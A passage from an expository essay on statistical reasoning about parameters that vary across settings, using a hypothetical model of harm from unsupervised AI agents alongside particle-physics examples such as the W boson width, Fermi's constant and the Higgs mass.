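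In office A, the company could likewise add a discrepancy term, δ, and write harm = λ × autonomy + δ. The data would fit λ = 1 with no discrepancy, or λ = 2 with a discrepancy of −1 per hour. Only someone who already knew about access could choose between them. The term is still worth including because it makes the company admit that λ is uncertain.

### Drift without a missing mechanism

A change in λ may have a more mundane explanation, such as two offices recording harm in different units. The analyst should check this first because it takes almost no effort.

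The difference may also be noise. Suppose one office estimates λ as 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3, and another estimates it as 1.5 with a standard error of 0.4. The difference of 0.5 has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so it is no larger than we would expect by chance. If the estimates were 1.0 and 4.0 with the same standard errors, the difference would be six standard errors and would need an explanation. Comparing only the highest and lowest of many estimates exaggerates the difference, just as picking the best of 20 scores inflates the result.

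Physicists face this question with the W boson's width, a measure of how quickly it decays. The Particle Data Group's 2026 review compares three results, in GeV: 2.195 ± 0.083 from one collider, 2.046 ± 0.049 from another and 2.202 ± 0.047 from a third experiment. If all three measured the same quantity and their errors were right, they would disagree at least this much 5.3% of the time. The group averages the results and multiplies the average's uncertainty by 1.7. This is a sensible response to mild disagreement, because the group avoids both claiming a new mechanism and treating the results as consistent.

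Different populations can also produce different values. Suppose an hour of autonomy causes 1 unit of harm in office software and 4 units in hospital software. A company with 10% of its agents in hospitals will find λ = 1.3, and one with half of them there will find λ = 2.5. These values differ only because the mix of workplaces does. The kind of workplace is in a sense a missing variable, but the company may not need to explain why the rates differ. It can report the two rates separately and weight them by each customer's mix.

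### Constants that stay free

Some numbers remain free parameters even in the best theory available. The Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every force except gravity, doesn't determine the masses of particles such as the electron or the strength of the force between quarks. The CMS Collaboration's *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?* calls the Higgs boson's mass a free parameter that physicists have to measure, and gives a value of 125.065 GeV. Similarly, a company could find that the coefficient of 2 in harm = 2 × autonomy × access holds in every office without being able to derive it.

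Fermi's constant is still on the list of measured inputs too, according to the 2017 edition of the Particle Data Group's review. In the Standard Model, the W's mass is M = gv/2, where v is the strength of the Higgs field in empty space. Putting this into the formula for G cancels g and leaves

G = 1 / (√2 × v²)

so v is about 246 GeV. The theory explains why Fermi's formula works and where it fails, but it doesn't determine v. Physicists get v by measuring G. The advance was that a few free numbers now account for far more observations, including those at energies where Fermi's theory is useless.

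Expecting a mechanism behind every unexplained number can also lead researchers astray. After the W was added to the theory, collisions between W bosons raised the same difficulty at about 1.2 TeV (1,200 GeV). Willenbrock expected either the Higgs boson or a new strong force to resolve it, and experiments found the Higgs in 2012. He also argued that new physics should replace the simplest Higgs theory by about 3 TeV, because otherwise v would require an implausibly exact cancellation between large numbers. Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner, was a leading candidate. So far, no such new physics has appeared. The Particle Data Group's *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (2026) reports major exclusions for supersymmetry, and Brigham (2026), in *Most comprehensive study yet of the Higgs boson at CMS*, reports no significant deviation from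 the theory. The first argument was stronger because, without the Higgs or something like it, the theory would have stopped making usable predictions at a known energy, whereas the cancellation is only surprising.

A constant value also doesn't prove that the mechanism is complete. If every office gave its agents access of 0.5, λ would be 1 everywhere, and the company might reasonably treat it as a general fact about AI agents. The first office to raise access to 1 would get twice as much harm from every unsupervised hour, and the company could not have predicted this from its earlier data.
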